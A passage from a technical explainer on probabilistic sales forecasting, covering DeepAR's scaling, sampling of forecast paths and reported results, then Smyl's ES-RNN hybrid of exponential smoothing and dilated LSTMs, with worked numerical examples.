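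Salinas and colleagues drew 2 million windows from Amazon's data, each with a 52-week conditioning range and a 52-week prediction range. They computed the log-likelihood over both ranges, since the same network processes both. Because a window can start at any date, a time step's position in the window doesn't indicate its date, so the covariates have to supply it.

A window may also begin before the item went on sale, with zeros filling the empty weeks, if the retailer has sales data for the whole prediction range. For the retailer, this adds up to 16 windows per item and trains the network to forecast products with little or no history. SageMaker is stricter about very new items and leaves series shorter than the prediction range out of training.

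Padding zeros are different from missing values. If an item is out of stock for two weeks, its recorded sales are zero but its demand is unknown. A model that treats those zeros as actual demand will forecast too low. The retailer will then order too little and run out again, which lowers the next forecast further. To avoid this, Salinas and colleagues treat sales in those weeks as missing. The network replaces each missing input with a random draw from its own forecast distribution for that week. The log-likelihood omits that week's term, so training doesn't fit the weights to the sampled value.

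They did not publish a test of this procedure, partly because scoring forecasts against incomplete data requires non-standard measures. In practice, the retailer has to mark the stock-outs itself. AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm* specifies that missing sales be encoded as null or "NaN" and that covariates have no gaps. A week in which the item sold 12 units and then ran out is harder to handle, because marking it as missing discards the fact that demand was at least 12.

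### Items of very different sizes

A few of Amazon's products sell in huge numbers, while most sell very little. This range causes numerical problems for a shared network. An LSTM's activation functions level off outside a narrow range, so the network cannot respond well to inputs of both 0.5 and 50,000. In *The Effectiveness of Discretization in Forecasting*, Rabanser, Januschowski and colleagues (2020) add that scaling helps a model learn patterns that don't depend on size. For example, a textbook's sales peak at the same time of year whether it is popular or obscure.

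DeepAR divides each item's past sales by a scale factor, which is 1 plus the average over the $c$ weeks of the conditioning range, and reverses the scaling at the output. If $o_\mu$ and $o_\alpha$ are the raw outputs of the network, the negative binomial parameters are

$$\nu_i=1+\frac1c\sum_{t=1}^{c}y_{i,t},\qquad \mu=\nu_i\,\text{softplus}(o_\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{softplus}(o_\alpha)}{\sqrt{\nu_i}}.$$

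For real-valued data, a forecaster could divide the series by $\nu_i$ before training. This does not work for counts, because dividing 37 sales by 100 gives 0.37, and a negative binomial assigns probability only to whole numbers.

For example, if an item has $\nu=100$ and raw outputs of 0.84 and −0.43, the softplus turns those outputs into 1.2 and 0.5. The mean is 100 × 1.2 = 120 and $\alpha$ is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The variance is 120 + 0.05 × 120² = 840, so the standard deviation is about 29, or 24% of the mean. A slow item with $\nu=1.25$ and the same outputs has a mean of 1.5, an $\alpha$ of about 0.45 and a variance of about 2.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.6, slightly more than the mean.

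Dividing by $\sqrt{\nu_i}$ assumes that items with higher sales vary less relative to their sales volume. Without the division, the faster-selling item would have a standard deviation of 86. The network can override this assumption by changing $o_\alpha$, but it has to learn to do so from the data.

The 1 in the formula keeps $\nu_i$ above zero for an item that sold nothing, but it also means that slow and fast items do not share quite the same pattern. The item with $\nu=100$ sold an average of 99 units a week, so a forecast of 120 is 21% above its average. The item with $\nu=1.25$ sold an average of 0.25 units a week, so a forecast of 1.5 is six times its average. To forecast 0.25, the network has to output 0.2 after the softplus, rather than a value near 1 as it would for the fast item's average. It can learn to do this because the scaled inputs of slow items are also small.

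The second difficulty is that uniform sampling of windows would rarely pick a big seller. DeepAR therefore picks windows with probability proportional to $\nu_i$. Suppose the retailer has 100 items with $\nu=100$ and 4,900 with $\nu=1.25$. The big sellers would supply 2% of the training windows under uniform sampling, but 62% under weighted sampling. Salinas and colleagues argue that fast-selling items can behave differently from slow ones and often matter more to the business. However, each slow item is sampled much less often. AWS describes SageMaker as sampling several windows at random from each series and does not mention weighting by size, so some implementations may not use it.

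Forecasters sometimes divide by the median or a trimmed mean instead, which a single huge week affects less, or subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Rabanser and colleagues, who include three of DeepAR's original developers, tested sorting the values into bins. Each bin has its own embedding, and the network outputs a probability for every bin instead of the parameters of a curve. The network isn't given the order of the bins, yet binning almost always improved accuracy over scaled real-valued inputs, both in DeepAR and in two other kinds of network. The type of binning mattered less than whether the values were binned at all. Mean scaling is a reasonable default, but better input formats may exist.

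### Results of the original tests

Salinas and colleagues tested DeepAR on five data sets. Three were public: monthly sales of 1,046 car parts, hourly electricity use of 370 customers, and hourly occupancy of 963 motorway lanes around San Francisco. The other two held weekly sales of Amazon products, with 39,700 series in ec-sub and about 535,000 in ec. Training and forecasting on the largest took less than 10 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

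For the three sales data sets, the earlier methods compared with DeepAR were exponential smoothing with automatic model selection, Croston's method for intermittent demand, a negative binomial autoregression and a state-space model developed at Amazon. The table gives $\rho$-risk relative to the best of these methods, averaged over the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles and several spans of time. Lower is better, and 1 means equal to the best. The table also includes two simplified versions of DeepAR, rnn-gaussian and rnn-negbin.

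| Model | Car parts | ec-sub | ec |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| rnn-gaussian | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| rnn-negbin | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |

DeepAR's three figures average 0.85, which matches the improvement of around 15% reported in the paper's abstract. The improvement ranged from 6% on car parts to 23% on the smaller Amazon collection.

On ec-sub, both simplified versions of DeepAR did clearly worse than the best earlier method, so training a recurrent network on many series was not enough by itself. One of them, rnn-negbin, has DeepAR's negative binomial output but lacks its scaling and weighted sampling. Adding these two features reduced the risk by 34% on ec-sub and 9% on ec, but by only 5% on car parts, where sales do not follow a power law.

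The rnn-gaussian model has a Gaussian output, simpler scaling and uniform sampling, so comparing it with DeepAR doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution. The car parts data give the best indication of that effect, because scaling and sampling mattered little there. Rnn-gaussian scored 1.19 and rnn-negbin 0.99, so most of the gap probably comes from using a Gaussian for small counts. No version changed only the scaling or only the sampling, so their separate contributions are unknown.

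Weighted sampling also concentrates training on the top-selling items, which contribute most to $\rho$-risk. The benefit might have been smaller under a measure that weights every item equally, such as MASE.

DeepAR's only competitor on the electricity and traffic datasets was matrix factorisation, which represents all the series as mixtures of a few shared patterns. DeepAR's total absolute error was 7% of total electricity use, against 16% for matrix factorisation. On traffic, the errors were 17% and 20%.

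These results are good evidence that DeepAR improved on Amazon's existing methods for its own products, but weaker evidence about other settings. The two Amazon data sets are private, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests, and both cover a single forecast year that began in September 2014. The only other neural networks compared were the simplified versions of DeepAR. All the figures here come from the 2019 preprint of the paper, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in 2020. *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (2020) retested DeepAR on sales data with the same Gaussian and negative binomial formulas.

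### Practical settings

Most users run DeepAR from an existing library, and the default settings differ between libraries. The table shows the defaults in SageMaker and, as of mid-2026, in the forecasting toolkit AutoGluon and in PyTorch Forecasting (*Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.deepar._deepar*).

| Setting | AWS SageMaker | AutoGluon | PyTorch Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | Student-t | Student-t | Gaussian |
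| Layers × cells per layer | 2 × 40 | 2 × 40 | 2 × 10 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lagged inputs | automatic | automatic | none |
| Conditioning range | user's choice | twice the horizon, at least 10 steps | user's choice |

Dropout disables a random part of the network at each training step to limit overfitting. The PyTorch Forecasting default has two layers of 10 cells, which amounts to only about 1,500 weights with a handful of inputs. It also lacks lagged inputs, so if a retailer runs it unchanged on weekly data with a short conditioning range, the network gets no direct information about last year's sales. When a published comparison reports results for "DeepAR" without its settings, the model could be any of these.

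For 5,000 items with weekly sales and an eight-week horizon, a sensible first attempt would use a negative binomial output, two or three layers of 40 cells, a conditioning range of 8 to 16 weeks and a lagged input from one year earlier. AWS advises starting with a conditioning range equal to the horizon and avoiding horizons of more than 400 steps, which make the model slow and less accurate. SageMaker and AutoGluon both default to a learning rate of 0.001, which Salinas and colleagues also used for the three public data sets. They stopped training when performance on held-out windows stopped improving. AutoGluon does this by default after 20 rounds without progress, whereas SageMaker does it only if the user enables it.

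SageMaker accepts as few as 300 observations in total, but this is a technical minimum. AWS says that DeepAR starts to outperform exponential smoothing and ARIMA when there are hundreds of related series, and that the older methods might do better on a single series.

Even thousands of series may not be enough if each contains little information. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) compared an untuned DeepAR that had a negative binomial output to a much simpler model on five collections of intermittent sales. The simpler model, which takes seconds to fit, estimates how often each item sells and how much, gives more weight to recent data, and pulls each estimate towards the average for other items. On the three monthly collections, which had between 2,509 and 5,000 series, the simpler model beat DeepAR by 7.8% on one and 2.8% on another, and tied on the third. DeepAR won on both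 daily collections, by 4% on one and by 9–18% on the other.

Bai and Chu attribute this pattern to the longer daily histories, which leave less to gain from borrowing an average. Another possible reason is that their simple model gives the same forecast for every future day, so it cannot capture differences between weekdays. Tuning might have helped DeepAR on the monthly data, but a retailer with short, sparse histories should at least try a simpler model first.

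### Common failures

The easiest mistake is to leave the default output distribution in place. None of the three libraries in the table defaults to a count distribution, so a retailer with slow-selling items will get forecasts that include fractional and negative sales. Rounding the negative values up to zero doesn't correct the model, because its weights were fitted using a distribution of the wrong shape. On car parts, using the wrong distribution appears to have reduced accuracy far more than omitting scaling and weighted sampling did.

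The scale factor can also reflect sales that are no longer relevant. Suppose an item sold 200 units a week for 40 weeks and has sold 10 a week for the last 12. With a 52-week conditioning range, $\nu$ is about 157, so recent sales enter the network as 0.06. An output error of 0.05, trivial for most items, then shifts the forecast by about 8 units. With a 12-week range, $\nu$ is 11 and the same error shifts the forecast by about half a unit.

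New items have the opposite problem, because the padding zeros count towards the average. Four weeks of sales at 50 units, preceded by 48 zeros, give a $\nu$ of less than 5. A short conditioning range helps in both cases, and lagged inputs can still supply the yearly pattern. But if the range is too short, the scale of an intermittent item will fluctuate depending on whether it sold recently.

Two networks trained with identical settings and data will give different forecasts, because each run starts from random weights and draws random windows. Damato and colleagues found that larger architectures such as transformers were less accurate and less stable than TiDE, a small feed-forward network, and they class DeepAR among the large models. The retailer can train the same model from five random seeds and compare the scores. If a new setting improves the score by less than the typical gap between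 seeds, the improvement might be luck. Combining the five networks' forecasts also reduces the influence of any single run, but training five networks takes five times as much compute.

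## Producing multi-step forecasts from a trained DeepAR

A trained DeepAR forecasts one week at a time. After the first week of an eight-week forecast, it has no actual sales to use as the previous week's input, so it uses values drawn from its own forecasts.

### Drawing sample paths

Salinas and colleagues call this procedure ancestral sampling. For one item it works as follows:

1. Run the network over the conditioning range using actual sales, and save the resulting hidden state.
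2. Enter the last observed sales and the first forecast week's covariates. The network outputs the parameters of that week's distribution.
3. Draw one value at random from this distribution.
4. Divide the value by the item's scale factor $\nu$, enter it with the next week's covariates, and draw from the new distribution. Continue to week eight. The eight values form one sample path.
5. Return to the saved state and repeat until there are 200 paths, the number used in the original tests.
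6. To find a quantile for any week, sort that week's 200 values. The 0.9 quantile is roughly the 180th.

The network updates its hidden state by the same formula as in training, with draws in place of actual sales.

Suppose the forecast for the first week has a mean of 120 units. One path might draw 160, after which the network forecasts a mean of 135 for the second week. Another might draw 90, followed by a mean of 112. The 200 paths share a distribution only in the first week, so the forecast for week eight is a mixture of many distributions. It can be skewed or have two peaks even if the network outputs a Gaussian at every step.

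The feedback also determines how uncertainty grows. If each week's sales have a standard deviation of 20 around that week's mean, and the draws don't affect later means, week eight is no more uncertain than week one. If each week's mean equals the previous draw, the standard deviation reaches 57 by week eight. DeepAR learns the strength of this link from the data, along with any seasonal changes in the spread. ISSM, the earlier state-space model from Amazon, assumes that uncertainty grows linearly. On the larger Amazon data set, DeepAR's uncertainty grew overall, with an additional rise in the fourth quarter that reversed soon afterwards. That is plausible for a retailer with a busy holiday season, although Salinas and colleagues showed it only in a chart and did not report coverage by season.

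### Why the paths matter

A retailer that orders stock for several weeks needs a quantile of total sales, and it cannot get one by adding up weekly quantiles. Suppose sales in each of two weeks follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The 0.9 quantile for each week is about 126, and two of these add up to 251. If $r$ is the correlation between the weeks, the 0.9 quantile of the total is actually

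$$Q_{0.9}=200+1.28\times20\sqrt{2+2r}.$$

The quantile of the two-week total is about 236 units if the weeks are independent and 244 if their correlation is 0.5. It reaches 251 only if the two weeks always rise and fall together. It falls to 226 if the correlation is −0.5, as could happen when a promotion in the first week takes sales from the second. The error from adding the weekly quantiles grows with the number of weeks. For eight independent weeks, their sum is 1,005 units, while the correct quantile of the total is about 872.

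Adding weekly means gives the mean of the total, but adding weekly medians or other quantiles does not generally give the same quantile of the total. For example, a spare part that sells 5 units in four weeks out of ten, and otherwise nothing, has a weekly median of 0. If sales are independent from week to week, its median total over eight weeks is 15. Its weekly 0.9 quantiles add up to 40, while the 0.9 quantile of the total is 25.

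*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Any set of continuous weekly distributions is compatible with more than one joint distribution, and these give different probabilities for events that depend on several weeks. For example, suppose demand has a 10% chance of exceeding a warehouse's capacity in each of eight weeks. The chance of exceeding it at least once is 57% if the weeks are independent, but only 10% if it always happens in all eight weeks or in none.

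Sample paths avoid the problem because each one is a complete simulated future. The retailer adds up the eight values in each path and then sorts the 200 totals.

This helps only if the correlations in the paths are realistic. Salinas and colleagues tested them on ec-sub, the smaller Amazon data set, by shuffling each week's sampled values among the paths, which leaves every weekly distribution unchanged but destroys the link between weeks. They then measured coverage at each forecast percentile. Shuffling made no difference for a single week, but for total sales over nine weeks it worsened calibration and raised the 0.9-risk by 10%. The unshuffled forecasts were better calibrated overall than those from ISSM. The paper plots calibration as curves without summary figures, so the 10% is the only measurement of how much the correlations improved the forecasts.

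Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *PathFM*, which introduced a pretrained forecasting model that generates whole paths at once. They applied the same kind of shuffle to the model's forecasts on 94 tasks and scored the paths on six measures, including the total, the maximum and the time of first crossing a threshold. Shuffling raised the average error by 19%. Rearranging the values to follow a simple correlation between neighbouring steps, estimated from each series' history, raised it by only 4.5%. Most of the benefit of the model's original ordering therefore came from basic persistence, and a smaller part from whatever else the model had learned.

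Paths can also serve as scenarios for planning. Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming*, used them to plan production for two sets of retail sales data and compared each plan's cost with that of a planner with perfect foresight. By this measure, plans based on DeepAR's paths did 20% better on average than plans based on paths from a first-order autoregression, which predicts each value from the one before. This probably overstates the benefit because, for the Walmart data, they chose series on which the forecasting methods differed noticeably in accuracy, and they gave DeepAR the actual future temperatures and fuel prices.

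### Training on real sales, forecasting from simulated ones

During training, the network's inputs are real past sales, a practice called teacher forcing. When it forecasts beyond the first week, it uses its own draws instead. This would not matter with a perfect model, because the draws would follow the same distribution as real sales. But an imperfect model might draw values that are slightly too high. These give it an unfamiliar history, which can make the next week's forecast worse, and the errors can build up over later weeks. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

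A common remedy is scheduled sampling, which replaces a growing share of the real inputs with the network's own predictions as training goes on. Salinas and colleagues tried variants of it in preliminary experiments, but accuracy did not improve significantly and training took longer. They also saw no harm from the mismatch itself, although they published no figures on either point.

Scheduled sampling also has a theoretical weakness. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that its training objective is improper, so a network may fail to learn the true distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose an item sold 80 units and then 85, and scheduled sampling replaces the 80 with a draw of 130. The network then learns to forecast 85 after 130. After many such examples, it will give too little weight to the latest value, which weakens the correlations that make sample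 paths useful.

Later experiments, mostly with models that feed back a single predicted value instead of a random draw, have had mixed results. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, compared scheduled sampling with teacher forcing on three data sets. On ETTh1, a standard set of readings from an electricity transformer, scheduled sampling increased the squared error by 4–7%. On Mackey-Glass, a simulated chaotic series, it reduced the error by 3% at short horizons and 11% at long ones. On weather data there was no clear difference.

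Green and colleagues argue that the same recent values can require different forecasts depending on whether they are real or simulated. They therefore tried marking which of the network's inputs were simulated. This reduced the error on ETTh1 by 4–14% compared with teacher forcing, but the results varied widely, and on the weather data the short-horizon error was 58% higher on average.

The largest reported gains come from chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow very quickly. In *Flipped Classroom*, Teutsch and Mäder (2022) trained recurrent networks on six simulated chaotic systems. Scheduled sampling sometimes caused training to stop too early. Their best schedules instead started mostly with the network's own predictions and added more real values over time. These schedules reduced the error by up to 81% compared with using only real values or only predictions. However, *Learning from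 Predictions* (2023) reports that another method of training on a model's own predictions gave no significant benefit on the Mackey-Glass series, which is also chaotic.

Weekly sales are a much easier case, because an unusual week is normally followed by a return towards the usual seasonal level. The number of steps probably matters more. Bergsma, Zeyl and Guo (2023), in *SutraNets*, describe how errors accumulate harmfully when models generate long sequences one step at a time. They split each series into several lower-frequency series that each take fewer steps to generate, which improved accuracy on six real data sets. Some of the improvement may come from shorter sequences making long-range patterns easier to learn.

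There is little reason to change how DeepAR is trained for forecasts of eight weekly steps, but the risk of accumulating errors is more serious for hourly forecasts several weeks ahead. A simple check is to compare the sampled paths with actual sales over periods of the same length in a backtest. If the paths drift upwards or become more erratic than real sales ever were, errors are probably accumulating.

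### How many paths to draw

Because the paths are random, a second set of 200 would give slightly different quantiles. With $m$ independent paths, the standard error of the estimated quantile at level $q$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f(Q_q)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}},$$

where $f(Q_q)$ is the probability density at the quantile. The density is low in the tails, so extreme quantiles are harder to estimate. The table gives standard errors in units for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20.

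| Quantile | 200 paths | 2,000 paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.975 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

With 200 paths, the 0.99 quantile depends on the two or three highest values. The probabilities of rare events are just as hard to estimate. An event with a true probability of 1% under the model occurs in about two paths out of 200, and the standard error of the estimate is 70% of the probability itself. Reducing that to 10% takes about 9,900 paths.

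Too few paths can also make intervals too narrow. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of paths from 32 to 1,024, the coverage of PathFM's 80% intervals rose by 4 percentage points.

For a single week, the retailer can reduce the sampling error without drawing more paths. On each of the 200 paths, the model produces a full distribution for week eight before the final draw. The retailer can calculate the exact probability of selling more than 150 units under each distribution and average the 200 probabilities, which removes the randomness of the last draw. But if the output distribution fits the tails poorly, even 10,000 paths will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantile.

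The model has to sample the weeks within a path in order, but it can sample different paths in parallel. An eight-week forecast for 5,000 items takes 8 million draws. Even the largest of the original tests, which needed about 5.6 billion draws, took less than 10 hours in all. Computing time is more of a concern for forecasts that have to be updated every few minutes, or for networks much larger than DeepAR.

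### Forecasting all the weeks at once

The main alternative is a direct model, usually trained on pinball loss, which outputs quantiles for all eight weeks in one pass. It doesn't feed its forecasts back into itself, so it has no mismatch between training and forecasting and no Monte Carlo error. The forecaster also doesn't have to choose a family of distributions.

Direct models are faster as well. The first version of Amazon's pretrained model Chronos sampled paths, while its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles. According to Perez-Diaz and colleagues, the developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts after the change. The newer models also differ in other ways, so the change of output may not explain the gain in accuracy.

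Direct quantile models forecast faster than sampling but are less flexible. Weekly quantiles don't determine the distribution of total sales, and a model trained on quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 gives no reliable estimate of the 0.99 quantile. A retailer that always orders for eight weeks could train a direct model on eight-week totals, but would need another model if the supplier's lead time changed to six weeks. With sample paths, the retailer can estimate any quantile of total sales over any span within the horizon.

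A forecaster can also add correlations to weekly quantiles afterwards using a copula, a function that describes dependence separately from the individual distributions. The forecaster estimates the correlation between neighbouring weeks from the item's history and draws correlated ranks, such as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75. The path then takes the 0.8 quantile for the first week, the 0.7 quantile for the second, and so on. In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) found that a copula produced paths orders of magnitude faster than step-by-step sampling, and that the paths were better because errors did not accumulate.

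Yao and colleagues tested this approach on TimesFM-3, a pretrained model from Google that outputs quantiles. On their path score, where 0 matches a seasonal naive forecast and 1 is perfect, TimesFM-3 scored 0.49 with independent weeks and 0.54 with correlations and improved tails. The larger version of PathFM, which generates its own paths, scored 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant. But when both models could use only the last 64 values, PathFM was significantly better. A short history gives a poor estimate of the correlation, so a copula fitted to one item's past is least suitable for new products. DeepAR learns its correlations from all the items together.

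### How pretrained models extend their forecasts

Many pretrained models combine the two approaches. They forecast a block of steps (64, for example) directly, then feed something back into the model to forecast the next block. Adler and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

| Method | What the model receives as recent history | Runs per block | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point feedback | The median or mean forecast | 1 | TimesFM 2.0, Chronos-Bolt |
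| Branching | Each of nine quantile forecasts, in separate runs | 9 | Moirai 2.0 |
| Trajectories | Random draws, in separate runs | 1 per path | Toto |

Point feedback takes the least computation, but it treats the median of the first block as if it had been observed, so the second block's forecast ignores the uncertainty in the first. Branching keeps some of that uncertainty. Each of the nine runs produces nine quantiles, and the method reduces the resulting 81 values per step to nine before continuing. The trajectory method is closest to DeepAR's.

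On forecasts of 256 steps, trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching for the same block length, but both methods were overconfident. Branching did especially badly with short blocks of 16 or 32 steps, where its intervals often contained over 15 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have. TiRex and YingLong, two models that can forecast all 256 steps without feedback, took far less computation and tended to be better calibrated than either method. This supports using direct forecasts for long horizons when the user needs only separate quantiles for each step.

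Sampling in blocks can also lose the dependence between steps, because these models output a separate distribution for each step and the draws within a block are independent unless something else links them. That may be why the first version of Toto did worse than a seasonal naive forecast on two of Yao and colleagues' measures, step-to-step changes and the maximum over the horizon. DeepAR avoids this problem because it samples one step at a time, and each draw affects the next.

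## Building and training the exponential-smoothing hybrid

Amazon built DeepAR for products whose dates, prices and categories it knew. Slawek Smyl had far less information in the M4 competition. The 100,000 series came from many sources, and each was a list of positive numbers with no starting date. Contestants knew that a series was monthly, for example, but not whether its first value was for January or July. The monthly series ranged in length from 42 values to 2,794. The only other information was which of six domains, such as finance or macroeconomics, each series came from.

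A shared network has little chance of learning seasonal patterns from such data. One series might peak every December and another every July, and without dates the data don't show which month is which. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes a solution, ES-RNN, in which each series has its own exponential smoothing formulas to track its level and seasonal pattern. A network shared by many series then forecasts how each one will move relative to its level.

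### Why fixed scaling and prior seasonal adjustment fail

Rescaling each series so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is a common way to prepare series of different sizes for a network, but it works badly for forecasting. A growing series will soon go above 1, outside the range of the training data. The rescaling also hides the strength of a trend, because a series that grows from 100 to 110 then looks much like one that grows from 100 to 200.

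Inputs near zero also have little effect on training, because the correction to a network's weights depends on the size of the input as well as the error. Suppose an item's sales grew from 10 to 1,000 units a week. After rescaling, an early rise from 10 to 11 units becomes a move from 0 to 0.001, while a later rise from 900 to 990 becomes a move from 0.90 to 0.99. Both are increases of 10%, but the network would learn almost entirely from the second.

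Smyl therefore wanted a divisor that adapts quickly as the series changes. DeepAR's scale factor adapts slowly because it averages over the whole conditioning range. For the item whose sales fell twelve weeks ago from 200 units a week to 10, DeepAR with a 52-week range divides by about 157. An exponentially smoothed level with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 would have fallen to about 13.

The usual remedy for differing seasonal patterns is to estimate each pattern with a separate statistical procedure and remove it before training. Smyl had tried this on data from the M3 competition. The resulting networks beat classical methods on yearly series, which have no season, but not on monthly ones. One reason is that these procedures tend to be least reliable near the end of a series, which matters most for the forecast. Another is that their designers wanted a good statistical description of the past, which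 is not necessarily a good input for a network. In the Holt-Winters method, the seasonal factors are part of the forecasting model. Smyl had already built extensions of Holt-Winters that were more accurate than these networks in every category of the M3 data, and decided to treat seasonality the same way in a network.

### The level and seasonal updates

ES-RNN uses the Holt-Winters formulas without the trend, which the network supplies instead. A non-seasonal series has only a level, updated as in simple exponential smoothing.

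With one seasonal cycle of length $m$, each position in the cycle has a factor $s$, and the model updates both:

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+m}=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t.$$

Hourly data has a daily cycle of 24 steps and a weekly cycle of 168, so it needs a second set of factors $u$ with its own coefficient $\gamma$:

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t u_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},\quad s_{t+24}=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t u_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t,\quad u_{t+168}=\gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t s_t}+(1-\gamma)\,u_t.$$

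Smyl used the level alone for yearly data and a single seasonal cycle for quarterly, monthly and weekly data. The paper's text also treats daily data as non-seasonal, but its table of settings lists a seven-day cycle.

For example, a quarterly sales series might have a level of 100 and a fourth-quarter seasonal factor of 1.2. If fourth-quarter sales are 132, dividing by the factor gives 110, so with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 the new level is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103. Sales were 132/103, or about 1.28, times the new level. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, next year's fourth-quarter factor is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 1.2, or about 1.216.

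### From a window of data to a forecast

The network receives a window of recent values. The software divides each value by the latest level and by the seasonal factor for its own position in the cycle, then takes the logarithm:

$$x_\tau=\log\frac{y_\tau}{\ell_t\,s_\tau}\qquad\text{for each time }\tau\text{ in a window ending at }t.$$

In the example, the fourth-quarter value becomes log(132/(103 × 1.2)), or about 0.066, so the seasonally adjusted value was roughly 7% above the level. Most inputs are close to zero whatever the size of the series. The logarithm also limits the influence of outliers, since a value ten times the level enters the network as 2.3.

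From this window, the network produces one number for each step of the horizon, and the software reverses the preparation:

$$\hat y_{t+k}=\exp\!\big(\text{NN}(x)_k\big)\;\ell_t\;s_{t+k}.$$

If the first output is 0.02 and the next quarter's seasonal factor is 0.9, the forecast is exp(0.02) × 103 × 0.9, or about 94.6. The network forecasts 2% growth relative to the level, and the result is far below the last value of 132 only because the first quarter is a weak season.

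If every output were zero, the forecast would match ordinary exponential smoothing with a season and no trend. Outputs of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on describe steady growth of about 2% a quarter, and outputs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.035 describe growth that slows. ES-RNN thus replaces Holt's straight line with a curve whose shape the network learns from many series.

For M4's quarterly series, the network outputs all eight quarters of the forecast at once, so ES-RNN never takes its own forecasts as inputs. This avoids the mismatch between training and forecasting that affects DeepAR. Eight quarters is two seasonal cycles, so the forecast for the second year has to reuse the seasonal factors of the first.

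For training, the software slides a pair of adjacent windows along each series. The output window is as long as the horizon. The input window covers at least one full seasonal cycle, or roughly the length of the horizon if there is no season, and Smyl chose its exact size by backtesting. A series of 40 quarters, with 4 quarters of input and 8 of output, provides 29 window positions. The LSTM's state carries over from one position to the next, so the network receives recent values directly and retains information about earlier ones. Smyl found that entering a window of values worked better than entering one value at a time.

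The other input is the domain of the series, encoded as six numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The competition code also added a little random noise to the prepared values (Smyl et al., 2018). Smyl thought summary features, such as the strength of the seasonal pattern, were generally worth adding, but many M4 series were too short for the longer windows these features would need.

The method requires positive data because it takes logarithms and divides by the level. Autonlab's *Pytorch Implementation of the ES-RNN*, from Carnegie Mellon University, does not accept negative values and requires every series to start above zero. A spare part that sells nothing in six weeks out of ten is a poor fit for the original formulas, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. DeepAR with a count distribution is a more natural choice for such items.

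### One gradient descent for local and shared parameters

In ES-RNN, each series has its own smoothing coefficients and initial seasonal factors, which are constants. Each series also has its own level, current seasonal factors and network memory, which are states that change as the model steps through the series. The network's weights are constants too, but all the series in the same group share them. Classical exponential smoothing has no shared weights, and most global networks have no constants specific to one series.

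A monthly series has 12 initial seasonal factors and two smoothing coefficients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For M4's 48,000 monthly series, that makes 672,000 local constants. Gradient descent fits these constants at the same time as the shared weights. This is possible because the smoothing formulas are simple arithmetic, so the software can calculate how a small change in a series' $\alpha$ would have changed its levels, then the network's inputs, and finally the forecast error. The software keeps $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1 by adjusting an unrestricted number for each and passing it through a sigmoid function, and it uses an exponential to keep the initial seasonal factors positive.

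Standard exponential-smoothing software usually chooses $\alpha$ so that the method's own one-step forecasts fit the past well, whereas ES-RNN trains $\alpha$ jointly with the network to improve the network's forecasts over the whole horizon. The coefficients change during every epoch, or pass through the data, so the software has to recompute all the levels and seasonal factors and prepare the inputs again each time.

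Smyl needed software that could handle a partly different model for every series. He used DyNet, a library that rebuilds the sequence of calculations for each example. Many neural network programs fixed that sequence in advance, but PyTorch and newer versions of TensorFlow can also rebuild it for each example.

A retailer with weekly data would need 52 initial seasonal factors and two coefficients per item, or 270,000 local constants for 5,000 items. Each item's 54 constants have to be estimated mostly from its own 156 weeks of sales, so this part of the hybrid still has the local model's problem of too little data. But the retailer, unlike Smyl, knows the dates, so it could leave out the yearly factors and give the network the week of the year instead. *ES-dRNN* (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2021) took this approach for hourly electricity demand. Its smoothing formulas track only the weekly cycle,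 while calendar inputs help the network with the yearly one.

### The network

Smyl used dilated LSTMs, which use the state from several steps back instead of the previous step. With monthly data and a dilation of 12, the calculation for this December uses the state from last December directly. If the forget gate stays at 0.95, an entry in the cell state keeps 95% of its content over the year, compared with 54% in an ordinary LSTM, where it passes through the gate 12 times. Stacking layers with dilations of 1, 3, 6 and 12 lets the network combine recent movements with those of a quarter, half a year and a year ago. Ordinary LSTMs did slightly worse in Smyl's tests, and Smyl reports that networks without recurrence would have done worse still, although the paper gives no figures for either.

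Some of the networks have residual connections, which add the output of one part of the network to the output of the next. The later part then only has to learn a correction to the earlier part's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The quarterly network has a residual connection around the second of its two blocks. The monthly network has them around individual layers, a design that *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020) later applied to electricity demand.

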